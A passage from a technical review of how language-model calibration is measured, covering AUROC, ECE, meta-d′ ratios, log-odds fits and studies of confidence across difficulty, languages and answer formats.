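Thorndike's formula doesn't help here. The published figures give a correlation of about 0.26 between confidence and success. If the model's confidence varied twice as much over all the conjectures it might have considered, the corrected correlation would be 0.47, and if it varied three times as much, 0.63. Nobody knows the right value of U, but no value changes the model's 51-point overconfidence on the problems it chose. The formula's straight-line assumption also fails, because a line fitted to the 87 results reaches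 a success rate of zero at a confidence just below 50% and would predict negative success rates over most of the missing range.

A cut on confidence also tends to lower the AUROC, because it removes the problems that the model could most easily have marked as hopeless. The observed 0.714 may therefore understate how well the model's confidence would rank a wider set of conjectures. That figure is also very uncertain, because the nine solutions came from six families of related problems, and five of the nine came from just two families. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled a slightly larger set of 92 problems by family, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes 0.5, the value expected from random ranking. The evidence of overconfidence is much firmer, since the 95% interval for the success rate was 5.5% to 18.5%.

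Requiring the conjectures to be open is a second selection, and this one does depend on difficulty, because it leaves out problems that have already been solved. At any given confidence, a model's success rate is therefore likely to be lower on open conjectures than on conjectures in general. Some of this selection is visible in the data. Khaitan and colleagues excluded eight problems that already had solutions when the model gave its estimates, including two that the model had solved while compiling the list and rated at 99%. Using all 100 entries, and counting two answers that exploited gaps in the wording, gives 13 solutions and reduces the gap between confidence and success from 51 percentage points to 49.

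The list does not show the larger effect, because it leaves out conjectures that mathematicians settled years ago. To measure that effect, researchers could have the model estimate its chances on conjectures settled too recently for it to know the proofs, without telling it which were still open. But the selection does not excuse the model's estimates, because Khaitan and colleagues had asked for open problems, and the model could have taken into account that others had failed to solve them.

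The forecasts are also hard to score exactly, because the model estimated its chances of solving each problem within one or two sessions, while the attempts ran from August 12 to September 1. Khaitan and colleagues don't say how much effort went into each problem. Extra effort should have produced more solutions, so it can't explain why there were so few, but uneven effort could have affected the ranking.

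### Corrections in studies of language models

No calibration study of language models that uses Thorndike's formula has surfaced, though one may exist. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), on the evaluation of language models in conversation, uses a different classical correction, which allows for mistakes by an automated rater. If the rater recognises a share Se of the correct answers and a share Sp of the wrong ones, then

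true share correct = (observed share + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

For example, if a rater marks 70% of answers as correct, and recognises 95% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones, the true share of correct answers is 0.50/0.75 = 67%. This formula adjusts an average, so unlike Thorndike's it could change a bias score. However, it corrects for errors in marking the answers, not for how the questions were chosen. It also needs many checked answers. The study had only 48 for each version of the prompt, and the interval for the corrected difference between two versions included zero.

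Researchers can also control for difficulty when they choose the questions. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares models' calibration in African languages with their calibration on English questions of similar difficulty.

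## Which measures separate a model's bias from the difficulty of its tasks?

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* gives the example of a model that states 30% confidence on every question and gets 30% of them right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is near zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. The confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so the AUROC is 0.5.

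*A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy* (DanRKAlex, July 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on estimating how many species belong to various bird genera, families and orders, with a range for each estimate. GPT-4o was the best calibrated by ECE, but only because its flat confidence happened to match its flat accuracy. The test had 54 questions per model, too few to separate the strongest models.

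ECE can also be lower for the less useful of two models. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, imagines one model that always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, and another that is right 80% of the time and states 95% confidence when right and 60% when wrong. The first has an ECE of zero, while the second has an ECE of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16, even though its stated confidence distinguishes every wrong answer from every right one.

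Recalibration can lower a model's ECE while making its confidence scores worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the method GCM-ICL@50 gave Gemini 3.5 Flash an ECE of 0.008, compared with 0.076 for the model's own verbal statements of confidence. But its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the verbal statements. The paper highlights the best AUROC for each model but not the best ECE, because calibrators that flatten the scores get an ECE near zero.

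### Matching models on accuracy

Two models that express confidence in exactly the same way can have different ECEs because their accuracy differs. If both claim certainty on every answer, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 90%, their ECEs are 0.4 and 0.1. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore used three methods to compare models at matched accuracy. They made 120 comparisons, between small and large models and between thinking and non-thinking modes. The model with the lower ordinary ECE was also better calibrated under all three methods in only 28% of them.

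Matching accuracy this way creates a new problem because it selects answers by whether they are correct. Suppose two models are perfectly calibrated, one always stating 90% confidence and the other 60%. One of the methods gives the stronger model's wrong answers extra weight until its weighted accuracy falls to 60%. The stronger model then looks overconfident by 30 points, and the weaker one appears better calibrated.

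Another method keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. If the two models' successes are independent, both are right on 93% of those questions. The weaker model then looks underconfident by 33 points and the stronger one by only 3, so the stronger one ranks as better calibrated. The two methods give opposite rankings even though both models are calibrated. The frequent reversals that Yang and colleagues found show that ECE rankings are fragile, but the ranking at matched accuracy isn't necessarily the right one.

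### Matching questions on difficulty

AUROC doesn't change when a researcher discards correct answers at random, since it depends only on how confidence is distributed among the right answers and among the wrong ones. But it does depend on the range of difficulty. The judge from the earlier examples has a success probability of 0.9 on easy questions and 0.6 on hard ones, and its cue tells them apart 80% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.62 over an even mixture of the two but 0.5 on the hard questions alone, because its confidence on those is unrelated to whether its answers are right.

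Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured how much of a model's discrimination comes from telling easy questions from hard ones. Five reasoning models answered each competition mathematics or graduate science question many times. The researchers measured certainty as the gap between the scores of the most likely and twentieth most likely tokens, averaged over the response. The AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.80 across all questions, but only 0.58 among answers to the same question. Most of the apparent ability to spot mistakes was therefore an ability to spot hard questions, an ability that a test with a narrow range of difficulty would hide.

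Comparisons between languages have the same problem, because a question may be much harder for a model in Wolof than in English. St John Grimbly tested several ways of adjusting for this in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*. Seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered 500 four-option questions in English and in 16 African languages, and Grimbly used the probability of the chosen letter as the measure of confidence. The AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where the models were about half as accurate.

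Lower accuracy alone did not produce this gap. When Grimbly discarded correct English answers at random until the accuracies matched, the gap stayed the same. The gap depended on which questions were left. Grimbly ranked the questions by difficulty, using the share of 5,226 other models that got each one wrong in English.

| English questions in the comparison | African minus English AUROC | 95% interval |
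|---|---|---|
| All | −0.216 | −0.233 to −0.198 |
| Only the hardest, until accuracy matches | +0.015 | −0.039 to +0.056 |
| All, with more weight on hard ones until accuracy matches | −0.001 | −0.048 to +0.057 |
| All, compared at equal English difficulty | −0.191 | −0.209 to −0.172 |

The gap nearly disappears when the English set includes only its hardest questions, but most of it remains when the questions compared are equally difficult in English. Between 54% and 91% of the gap remains with a second difficulty score and other ways of weighting the questions.

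The two adjustments give different results because they treat the range of difficulty differently. Keeping only the hardest English questions removes the contrast between easy and hard questions, which produced much of the English AUROC. On the hardest tenth, the English AUROC was just 0.54. The African side of the comparison kept all its questions, so the cut lowered only the English AUROC. When Grimbly used the same hard questions in both languages, English again had a small advantage of 0.046.

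To compare languages at equal difficulty, Grimbly sorted the questions into ten groups by their difficulty in English, calculated the AUROC in each group for each language, and averaged the groups. This removes most of the contrast between easy and hard questions in both English and the other language. But questions that are equally hard in English are not equally hard in the other language. In the four easiest groups, the models' accuracy was 46 to 56 points lower in the African languages than in English. The models were probably close to guessing on many of those questions in the African languages, and confidence can't separate correct guesses from incorrect ones.

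The remaining gap could mean that the models' confidence is less informative in African languages, or that the questions are harder in those languages. Across models and groups, the difference in AUROC had a correlation of 0.86 with the difference in accuracy. The AUROC difference was near zero in groups where the accuracies were equal, but the models were close to guessing in both languages there, so these groups provide little evidence. Machine-translating the questions into English closed about a quarter of the gap at equal difficulty, but it also raised accuracy by 9 points, so it doesn't separate the two explanations either. A better test would use questions that the models answer equally well in both languages, at an accuracy well above chance.

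The choice of English questions also reversed the calibration result. ECE in the African languages was 0.19 higher than in English across all questions, but 0.09 lower than on the hardest English questions, because the models answered many of those confidently and incorrectly.

### Signal detection and the meta-d′ ratio

Psychologists have a measure that tries to allow for difficulty directly. It comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge can tell two things apart from how far it leans towards one of them. Suppose a model labels reviews as positive or negative. The hit rate is the share of positive reviews it labels positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative reviews it labels positive. With z for the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve,

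d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)).

The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two kinds of review in the model's internal evidence, and the criterion, c, is the point where the model switches labels. A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. A second model, with rates of 93% and 31%, also has a d′ of 2, but its c is −0.5. It tells the reviews apart equally well but leans towards "positive".

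Sensitivity also limits how well confidence can rank answers. The table shows this for an ideal judge that has no leaning and bases its confidence on all the evidence behind its choice. The calculation assumes normal curves of equal width.

| d′ | Share correct | AUROC of confidence | meta-d′ / d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 | 1 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 | 1 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 | 1 |

The judge uses its evidence perfectly on every task, but a researcher who saw only the AUROC would conclude that it knows itself better on the easier ones. The last column corrects for this by dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings, so the ratio gives the share of the available evidence that the ratings reflect. The ratio is meant to hold constant task difficulty, bias towards one label and the general level of confidence,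 although recent work in psychology has found that it doesn't do so completely.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the ratio to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". They answered 10,000 or 20,000 items per task and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model left some evidence unused.

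AUROC mostly followed how easy the task was, and its rank correlation with d′ was 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed between tasks while the ratio did not detectably change. DeepSeek judging sentiment had a higher AUROC but a lower ratio than Mistral judging speech and writing. Servajean and Servajean picked that pair to show that the two measures can disagree. When they compared models on the same task, the measures mostly agreed.

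Even a perfect ratio does not show whether a model is overconfident. A model that states 100% confidence when it is right and 99% when it is wrong perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, but it is badly overconfident about the wrong ones.

### Why the ratio fails on open questions

The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ can be calculated only for tasks with two kinds of item and two possible responses. A trivia question such as "Who wrote *Emma*?" has neither, so there is no false-alarm rate and no d′. Researchers can work around this by treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds of item and confidence levels as the responses. But then d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of correctness against confidence, so the ratio is near 1 whatever the model does.

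Cacioli reported such ratios for small open models answering trivia questions, but later withdrew them for this reason. The differences between the models' ratios closely tracked the relative spread of confidence among their right and wrong answers, with a rank correlation of 0.95. These differences arose because the assumption that the two curves are equally wide did not hold.

In place of the ratio, Cacioli used a measure from information theory:

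information score = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness).

The score is I/H, where H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before anyone sees the model's confidence, and I is the amount of that uncertainty the confidence removes. It is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if confidence identifies every mistake. It works for multiple-choice questions with any number of options and for open questions. In Cacioli's data, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on trivia.

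The new score doesn't serve the ratio's purpose, because it still depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. The judge with the 80% cue scores 0.04 on the even mixture of easy and hard questions, and 0 on the hard questions alone. A judge whose confidence equalled its exact probability of success on every question would score only 0.11 on the mixture, because the remaining variation in its results is luck. In Cacioli's data, the score ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC did.

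Grading errors can distort any of these measures. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), an earlier paper by Cacioli, used Llama 3 and Mistral as an example of ECE ranking models in the wrong order. Llama 3 had the lower ECE, but Mistral had the higher sensitivity, at 1.97 against 1.39. However, the automatic grader had missed many correct answers inside longer sentences, which affected the wordier Mistral most. After Cacioli corrected the grades and binned confidence differently, Mistral's sensitivity was 1.12 and Llama 3's was 1.35, so the example no longer holds. An apparent tendency for less accurate models to have more informative confidence also disappeared on one of the two question sets.

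### A slope and an intercept in log-odds

Unlike AUROC and the meta-d′ ratio, the line described earlier, relating the log-odds of the stated probability to the log-odds of the true frequency, gives the direction of a model's error. A slope α below 1 indicates stated probabilities that are too extreme, and an intercept β other than zero indicates a general tilt towards high or low probabilities.

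Suppose a judge rates half of a set of statements at 80% and half at 20%. The log-odds of those ratings are +1.39 and −1.39. If 65% of the first group and 35% of the second are true, the log-odds of the outcomes are +0.62 and −0.62. The slope α is 0.62/1.39 = 0.45 and the intercept β is 0, so the judge's ratings are too extreme but have no tilt. The table adds a judge whose ratings are too high and one that makes both errors.

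| Judge | True among those rated 80% | True among those rated 20% | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-extreme | 65% | 35% | 0.45 | 0 |
| Over-predicting | 70% | 10% | 1.10 | −0.67 |
| Both | 57% | 25% | 0.50 | −0.41 |

The first two judges come from the earlier example of folding, where a simple average missed one error or the other. The log-odds line shows both errors.

The slope α can improve while discrimination hardly changes. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, one group of 100 novices practised judging blood cells while seeing cautious probabilities from an accurate image classifier. Their average α rose from 0.29 to 0.55 when they later worked alone. With a β of zero, events they rated at 90% would happen 77% of the time instead of 65%. But they had mostly learned to make all their probabilities less extreme, and they improved no more than the other groups at telling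 cancerous cells from healthy ones.

Researchers can also use the fitted line to correct a model's confidence, a method called Platt scaling. Grimbly fitted it for each model and language on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. In the African languages, the ECE fell from 0.43 to about 0.05, while the AUROC stayed at 0.59. A line with a positive slope can't change how the answers rank by confidence, so any remaining problem is in the ranking. If the models answered only the questions they were most confident about and kept their error rate as low as in English, they could answer only 7.5% of the African-language questions, both before and after the correction.

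The intercept is harder to interpret when a model rates only its own answers. It describes accuracy at a stated confidence of 50%, and a model whose stated confidence is nearly always 90% or more provides almost no data there. The fit then extrapolates far beyond the observed values, so small changes in a few answers can shift α and β in opposite directions.

### Which measures change with the questions

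The log-odds line also depends on the mix of questions. The calibrated judge with the 80% cue reports 0.84 or 0.66. The next table shows its results on three tests that differ only in their share of hard questions.

| Measure | 50% hard | 75% hard | 100% hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias score | 0 | +0.048 | +0.096 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.048 | 0.096 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Log-odds slope α | 1 | 0.72 | 0 |
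| Log-odds intercept β | 0 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Slope of confidence against success probability | 0.36 | 0.36 | – |
| Bias score on the hard questions alone | +0.096 | +0.096 | +0.096 |

Every measure in the first five rows changes, although the judge does nothing differently. Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, list this dependence on the chosen questions among the reasons why calibration is not enough to evaluate a model's confidence. The last two rows stay the same because they describe what the judge reports at a given success probability. (On the test with only hard questions, there is nothing to fit a slope to.)

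Selecting items by confidence doesn't change the rest of the calibration curve. It also doesn't change α or β, as long as the log-odds line fits and at least two levels of confidence remain. The meta-d′ ratio should be roughly the same on an easy two-choice test as on a hard one. But if a single test mixes easy and hard items, the evidence no longer follows two simple normal curves, and the ratio becomes less reliable.

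The stable measures also have a drawback, because a calibrated judge doesn't score zero on them. The bolder judge from the earlier examples scores closer to zero, although its calibration on the full mixture is worse. Bias at a fixed difficulty is therefore a fair way to compare results from different tests, but it can't show on its own that a model misuses its information.

Researchers can combine the two kinds of measure by reweighting the questions to an agreed mixture. On the test with 75% hard questions, counting each easy question three times restores an even mixture, and the calibrated judge's bias score returns to zero. Researchers must choose the mixture and estimate how difficult each question is for the model. The estimates should come from attempts other than the ones being scored, so that lucky or unlucky answers in the scored attempts don't affect which questions count as easy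 or hard. The test must also include some easy questions, since no weighting can produce an even mixture from hard questions alone. Grimbly recommends that comparisons between languages report the adjusted gap next to the raw one, and name the questions and the difficulty score used for the adjustment.

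## What miscalibration remains once the range of tasks is accounted for?

Some miscalibration remains, and its size and direction vary from model to model. Two kinds of study show this. In one, different models answer the same questions, so the choice of questions can't explain why one model is overconfident and another underconfident. In the other, researchers know or can estimate the right probability for each question, so they don't have to infer it from a few right and wrong answers.

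### Equal accuracy, different confidence

A fair comparison needs two models that answer the same questions and get about the same share right, because a set that is hard for one model may be easy for another. OpenAI's GPT-o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro meet both conditions in the per-model results of Michael and colleagues. Their accuracy differed by at most 1.2 percentage points on all five question sets where models gave their own answers.

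| Question set | Correct, GPT-o3 | Correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Bias score, GPT-o3 | Bias score, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 86.1% | 84.9% | −0.03 | +0.14 |
| SciQ | 98.1% | 97.6% | −0.15 | −0.02 |
| SAT-EN | 97.7% | 98.8% | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| LSAT-AR | 96.5% | 96.5% | −0.15 | +0.01 |
| LifeEval | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the first four sets, GPT-o3's mean confidence was 13 to 17 points lower than Gemini's. Both models answered the same questions, with the same options and the same answer keys, so question selection, the number of options and any errors in the keys can't explain the gap. Random error near the top of the scale can't explain GPT-o3's underconfidence either. Errors as large as people's would lower mean confidence by about 4 points when nearly every answer is right, but GPT-o3's was 15 to 22 points too low on the three easiest sets. The gap between the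 models disappears on LifeEval, however, so GPT-o3 doesn't state lower confidence than Gemini on every task.

*Confidence Bench* allows similar comparisons on newer models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran 15 models three times on 200 questions, 50 in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, recalling a particular word from a well-known book, and facts nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a Madrid kiosk on a certain day. They wrote the questions by hand and kept them private, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. They counted a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, which makes a model that refuses often look better than it is. The table therefore includes only models that answered every time.

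| Model | Share correct | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was almost as accurate as Opus 4.6 but had twice its calibration error, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had twice the calibration error of Claude Sonnet 4. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's confidence levels were either near 25% or between 80 and 100%, and it was badly overconfident on the spatial and word-recall questions. Its Brier score was worse than the 0.247 it would have received with a constant confidence of 55%.

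The evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 is underconfident is weaker. The model looks underconfident in all four categories, but its overall bias can't be larger than its ECE of 7 points, and the random choice of 200 questions could shift its accuracy by about 3 points. An unbiased model would look underconfident in four independent categories about one time in sixteen.

The unknowable questions go against the hard-easy effect. They were by far the hardest for a human volunteer, who got 28% of them right, compared with 92% of the spatial questions. Yet even Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on them. Models mostly stated 25% confidence, and the stronger ones guessed right far more often than that. The prompt may have encouraged them to state 25%, because it gave that number for a random guess. The stronger models may also have been lucky, since there were only 50 questions and models tend to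 make the same plausible guesses. Still, it makes sense that models would be less overconfident about questions that are obviously unanswerable than about ones that only look easy.

Difficulty also did not fully explain calibration in *BAS* (2026), a study that scores confidence by how useful it is for decisions. Large models had near-zero ECE on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, and were severely overconfident in harder settings, as the hard-easy effect would predict. But a model that was less accurate than Llama 3.3 had much more reliable confidence.

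### Before and after instruction tuning

Many models come in a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. Comparing the two on the same cases shows how the further training affects confidence.

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 17 models on data from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Each prompt described a real respondent by age, sex and similar facts, and asked a question such as whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The model chose between A and B, and its confidence was measured as the probability it gave each letter. People with the same description have different incomes, so even a perfect forecaster would often be far from certain.

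The base models' probabilities were too close to 50%, and the instruction-tuned models' were too close to 0 or 100%. Cruz and colleagues also found that instruction tuning pushed the probabilities towards the extremes regardless of how uncertain the outcome was. The range of the tasks can't explain this over-extremity, because both kinds of model predicted the same outcomes for the same people.

But much of the error came from measuring confidence by the probability a model gave each answer letter. When Cruz and colleagues asked for the probability as a number instead, the instruction-tuned models were much better calibrated and only slightly worse at ranking people. So a tuned model can put nearly all its probability on the letter B and still give a reasonable estimate, when asked, of the chance that B is right.

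Later work complicates these 2024 results. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 31 datasets and found many calibration curves that were entirely above or entirely below the diagonal, rather than too extreme at both ends. The models often ranked cases well but gave probabilities that were consistently too low on some datasets and too high on others.

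Assuming the wrong base rate would make a model's ratings too high on some datasets and too low on others. Suppose 20% of the people in a dataset have some outcome, and a model weighs the evidence about each person correctly but starts from 50%. This multiplies the odds by four, so someone with a 20% chance gets a rating of 50%, and someone with a 50% chance gets 80%. On a dataset where 80% of people have the outcome, the same starting point would make the ratings too low. The choice of dataset would then determine the direction of the error, unless the prompt gives the model some way of knowing the base rate. Cruz and colleagues' prompts at least named the population, US residents in 2018, because a forecaster can't be calibrated to several populations at once.

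### Odds stated in the prompt

Some miscalibration remains even when the prompt gives the odds, so missing information can't explain it. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, had models complete sentences such as one about a boy who reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The chance of red is just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave the word "red" a probability of 99.7%. GPT-4o-mini often gave a higher probability to whichever colour came first, and Llama-3.1-8B to whichever came second, regardless of the numbers.

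This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks. Someone who must bet on one colour should bet on red every time, even without being sure of winning. A model's next-word probability measures how likely it is to write a word, which is different from how likely it rates the outcome. Lovering and colleagues did instruct the tuned models to match the odds, so these models failed at the task, but that failure doesn't show whether they would have stated a 99.7% chance of red.

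Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, asked TypeSafe AI's Jev for probabilities directly. Jev is a decision model, which returns probabilities for fixed answers and writes no text. Porcedda gave it 365 descriptions of events, each with a probability that follows exactly from its description. Some descriptions stated the probability, while others required a calculation with Bayes' rule. Porcedda tested Jev on each event in three formats, ten times per item.

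| Answer format | Average distance from the true probability |
|---|---|
| Probability that the statement is true | 0.08 |
| Expected position on ten levels from "completely false" to "completely true" | 0.11 |
| Choice between "True" and "False" | 0.24 |

The true probabilities are identical in all three rows, so the format alone tripled the error. In the True-or-False format, Jev over-predicted "True", especially when the event had a probability of at least 50%. A researcher who tested only that format would conclude that Jev is biased towards accepting statements, while one who tested only the first would find it fairly well calibrated.

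Porcedda suggests that Jev has a hidden third option, "uncertain", which the two-way choice leaves out. A correction based on this idea cut the average error from 0.24 to 0.12 and lowered a report of 63% to 40%, enough to reverse a decision. But Porcedda fitted the correction to the same items used to measure the error, so it would probably do less well on new ones. Other explanations could also produce the same curve.

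Turning a probability into words can also introduce error. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, simulated the output of a forecasting system and had nine language models choose a phrase to describe each forecast. The phrases did not match the size of the risks. Giving the models each forecast's most likely value and the amount of evidence behind it made them less sensitive to how the prompt framed the case, but the mismatch remained. The researchers conclude that the problem lies in the choice of words. This kind of miscalibration is harder to measure than a wrong percentage, however, because phrases such as "likely" have no agreed value.

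### Worlds with exact probabilities

The correct probability for a real question is rarely known, so *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses three artificial worlds where the researchers can calculate it but the model has to work it out. The models read short memos and judge whether a journal will accept a paper, whether a company will default on its debts, or whether an AI worker has leaked a secret.

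The leak world shows how the calculation works. The secret is one letter of the alphabet. The worker files a report whose name contains 16 random letters. Half the time, it replaces one of them with the secret letter, at a position that depends on the type of report. The memo gives the file name and says that the secret is among m letters, such as a to h. Suppose the letter at the relevant position is h.

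- If the worker leaked, an h appears there only when the secret is h, which has a chance of 1/26.
- If the worker did not leak, the secret must be among the m letters and the random letter must be h, which has a chance of m/26 × 1/26.

Leaking and not leaking were equally likely to begin with, so the probability of a leak is

(1/26) / (1/26 + m/26²) = 26/(26 + m).

That is 76.5% with eight possible letters and 96.3% with one. The probability is zero if the letter at the relevant position is not among the m letters.

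The other two worlds work the same way. Dai and colleagues specify how often each combination of facts occurs and which combinations lead to a default or an acceptance, then leave some facts out of the memo. By leaving out progressively more, they create three levels of uncertainty. The table shows how often the best possible guess would be right.

| World | Low uncertainty | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
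| Peer review | 96.6% | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| Leaked secret | 98.1% | 92.6% | 85.5% |
| Credit risk | 97.4% | 89.2% | 83.3% |

A forecaster who understood the credit world would average 97% confidence in its preferred answer at the low level and 83% at the high level. If a language model's confidence fell by less than these 14 percentage points, that would be compression, and luck in the scoring could not explain it.

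Dai and colleagues have not published that comparison. They asked 16 models for probabilities, but only at the medium level. At the low and high levels, they tested a standard statistical method and programs that an AI agent had written, and they scored both on accuracy. They also scored the models' probabilities by KL divergence, which has no sign. With p for the true probability and q for the model's,

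KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If the true probability is 70%, a report of 80% scores 0.028 and a report of 60% scores 0.022. A reader who sees 0.025 can't tell whether the model's report was too high or too low.

KL divergence does show whether a model's probabilities are useful. In the peer-review world at the medium level, a model that always reported the overall acceptance rate of 24% would be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, and its KL divergence would be about 0.36, based on the entropies that Dai and colleagues report. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, scored 0.20 with no example cases and 0.41 with 50, so with the examples it did worse than a model that always answered 24%. Always answering 50% would score about 0.50, so even a score of 0.41 could come as easily from probabilities that are too cautious as from ones that are too extreme. Comparing the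 individual predictions with the true probabilities would show which it was.

Small measured calibration errors can come from chance alone. In the same study, Dai and colleagues calculated the calibration error of the true probabilities using finite samples of outcomes. The error should have been zero, but it was positive at every sample size they tried and shrank as the samples grew. The measure takes the largest absolute gap, so chance gaps increase it instead of canceling out. ECE has the same weakness because it adds up absolute gaps.

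### Success probability by repeated sampling

Researchers can't calculate a model's probability of answering an ordinary question correctly, but they can estimate it by asking the question many times and measuring the share of correct answers. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the model's confidence with this share, rather than with the correctness of a single answer as is usually done. They call agreement between the two "capability calibration".

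The two are linked by a simple formula. Write s for the stated confidence on a question and p for the success probability. Averaged over questions,

(s − p)² = expected Brier score − p(1 − p).

Suppose a model has a 0.7 probability of answering a question correctly but states a confidence of 0.9. Its Brier score is 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so its expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Of this, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 is due to chance, and no improvement in the model's estimate of its success probability could remove it. The remaining 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the amount by which its confidence is too high.

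On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, this luck contributed about 0.035 for Olmo-3-7B, 0.054 for Qwen3-8B and 0.024 for gpt-oss-20b. A problem that a model gets right half the time contributes 0.25, so these models must have got most problems right almost always or almost never. A model whose confidence matched its success probability on each problem would therefore give most of them a confidence near 0 or 100%, so high confidence on such a test is not by itself a sign of a fault. But a single wrong answer is weak evidence of how likely the model is to solve a problem, because among problems that a model missed on one try, the success probability ranged from 0 to 1.

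Capability calibration suits a confidence that the model states before answering. A confidence stated afterward may also reflect information about that particular answer. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of success on a question, and states 95% confidence when it is right and 10% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 69.5%, almost equal to its chance of success, but the individual reports are far from 70%. Comparing each report with 70% would count useful information as error. The bias score avoids this problem because, over repeated answers, it compares the average confidence with the same 70%.

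Yang and colleagues use their method mainly to compare ways of estimating confidence, and the squared error they report doesn't show whether a model was overconfident or underconfident. In the agent study by Suvarna and colleagues, all three models were overconfident, by 13 to 41 points. With 32 attempts at each task, luck in the marking can't explain biases this large. The task descriptions may have hidden some of the difficulty, however, and the selection of tasks may have happened to be hard, making models look overconfident even if their estimates were well founded over a wider mixture of tasks.

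### Is the hard-easy effect on LifeEval real?

The miscalibration on LifeEval, the test on ages at death, is harder to dismiss as a statistical artifact. Luck plays no part in the scoring, and the prompt states how far off a guess may be, so sorting the questions by this allowed error uses only information available to the model. The perfectly calibrated judge looked biased on the hard and easy halves because it couldn't tell which half a question belonged to, and that explanation doesn't apply to LifeEval.

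The remaining miscalibration is at the ends of the confidence scale, where random errors push the average report toward the middle. Suppose a model's reports differ from the right probability only by random errors as large as people's, with a standard deviation of 14 points. The table compares the effect of these errors with the average bias of the eleven models. It assumes that questions with the same allowed error are equally difficult.

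| Allowed error | Actual chance of success | Mean confidence | Bias | Bias from scale ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.6% | 34.2% | +24.6 points | +2 points |
| 20 years | 92.0% | 80.5% | −11.5 points | −2.5 points |

Even if every one-year guess were certain to fail, errors of this size would add less than 6 points to average confidence. Larger errors don't explain the results either. Lifting the average from 9.6% to 34.2% would require errors with a standard deviation of about 95 points, which would also lower confidence at twenty years to about 66%, well below the observed 80.5%. The evidence is clearer for Claude Haiku 3, which stated around 80% even for one-year guesses, because errors that are equally likely to be too high or too low can't push an average past the middle of the scale.

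The models could also have easily calculated that 34% was too high. A guess at the age of death can be off by one year, so it covers three ages. For a 34% chance of success, about 11% of similar people would have to die at each of those ages. That happens among the very old, but it is impossible for someone aged 25.

The hard-easy effect on LifeEval is therefore mostly real miscalibration for the chat models. Their average coefficient of 0.732 means that bias changes by about 60 points between a one-year and a twenty-year question, and the ends of the scale could explain 4 or 5 of those points. The reasoning models' average coefficient of 0.168 corresponds to a change of about 14 points, so the same 4 or 5 points are a larger share of the effect. DeepSeek-R1's coefficient of 0.053 corresponds to 4 points, so the ends of the scale could account for all of it, although that model also clearly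 drew on the life tables in most of its answers.

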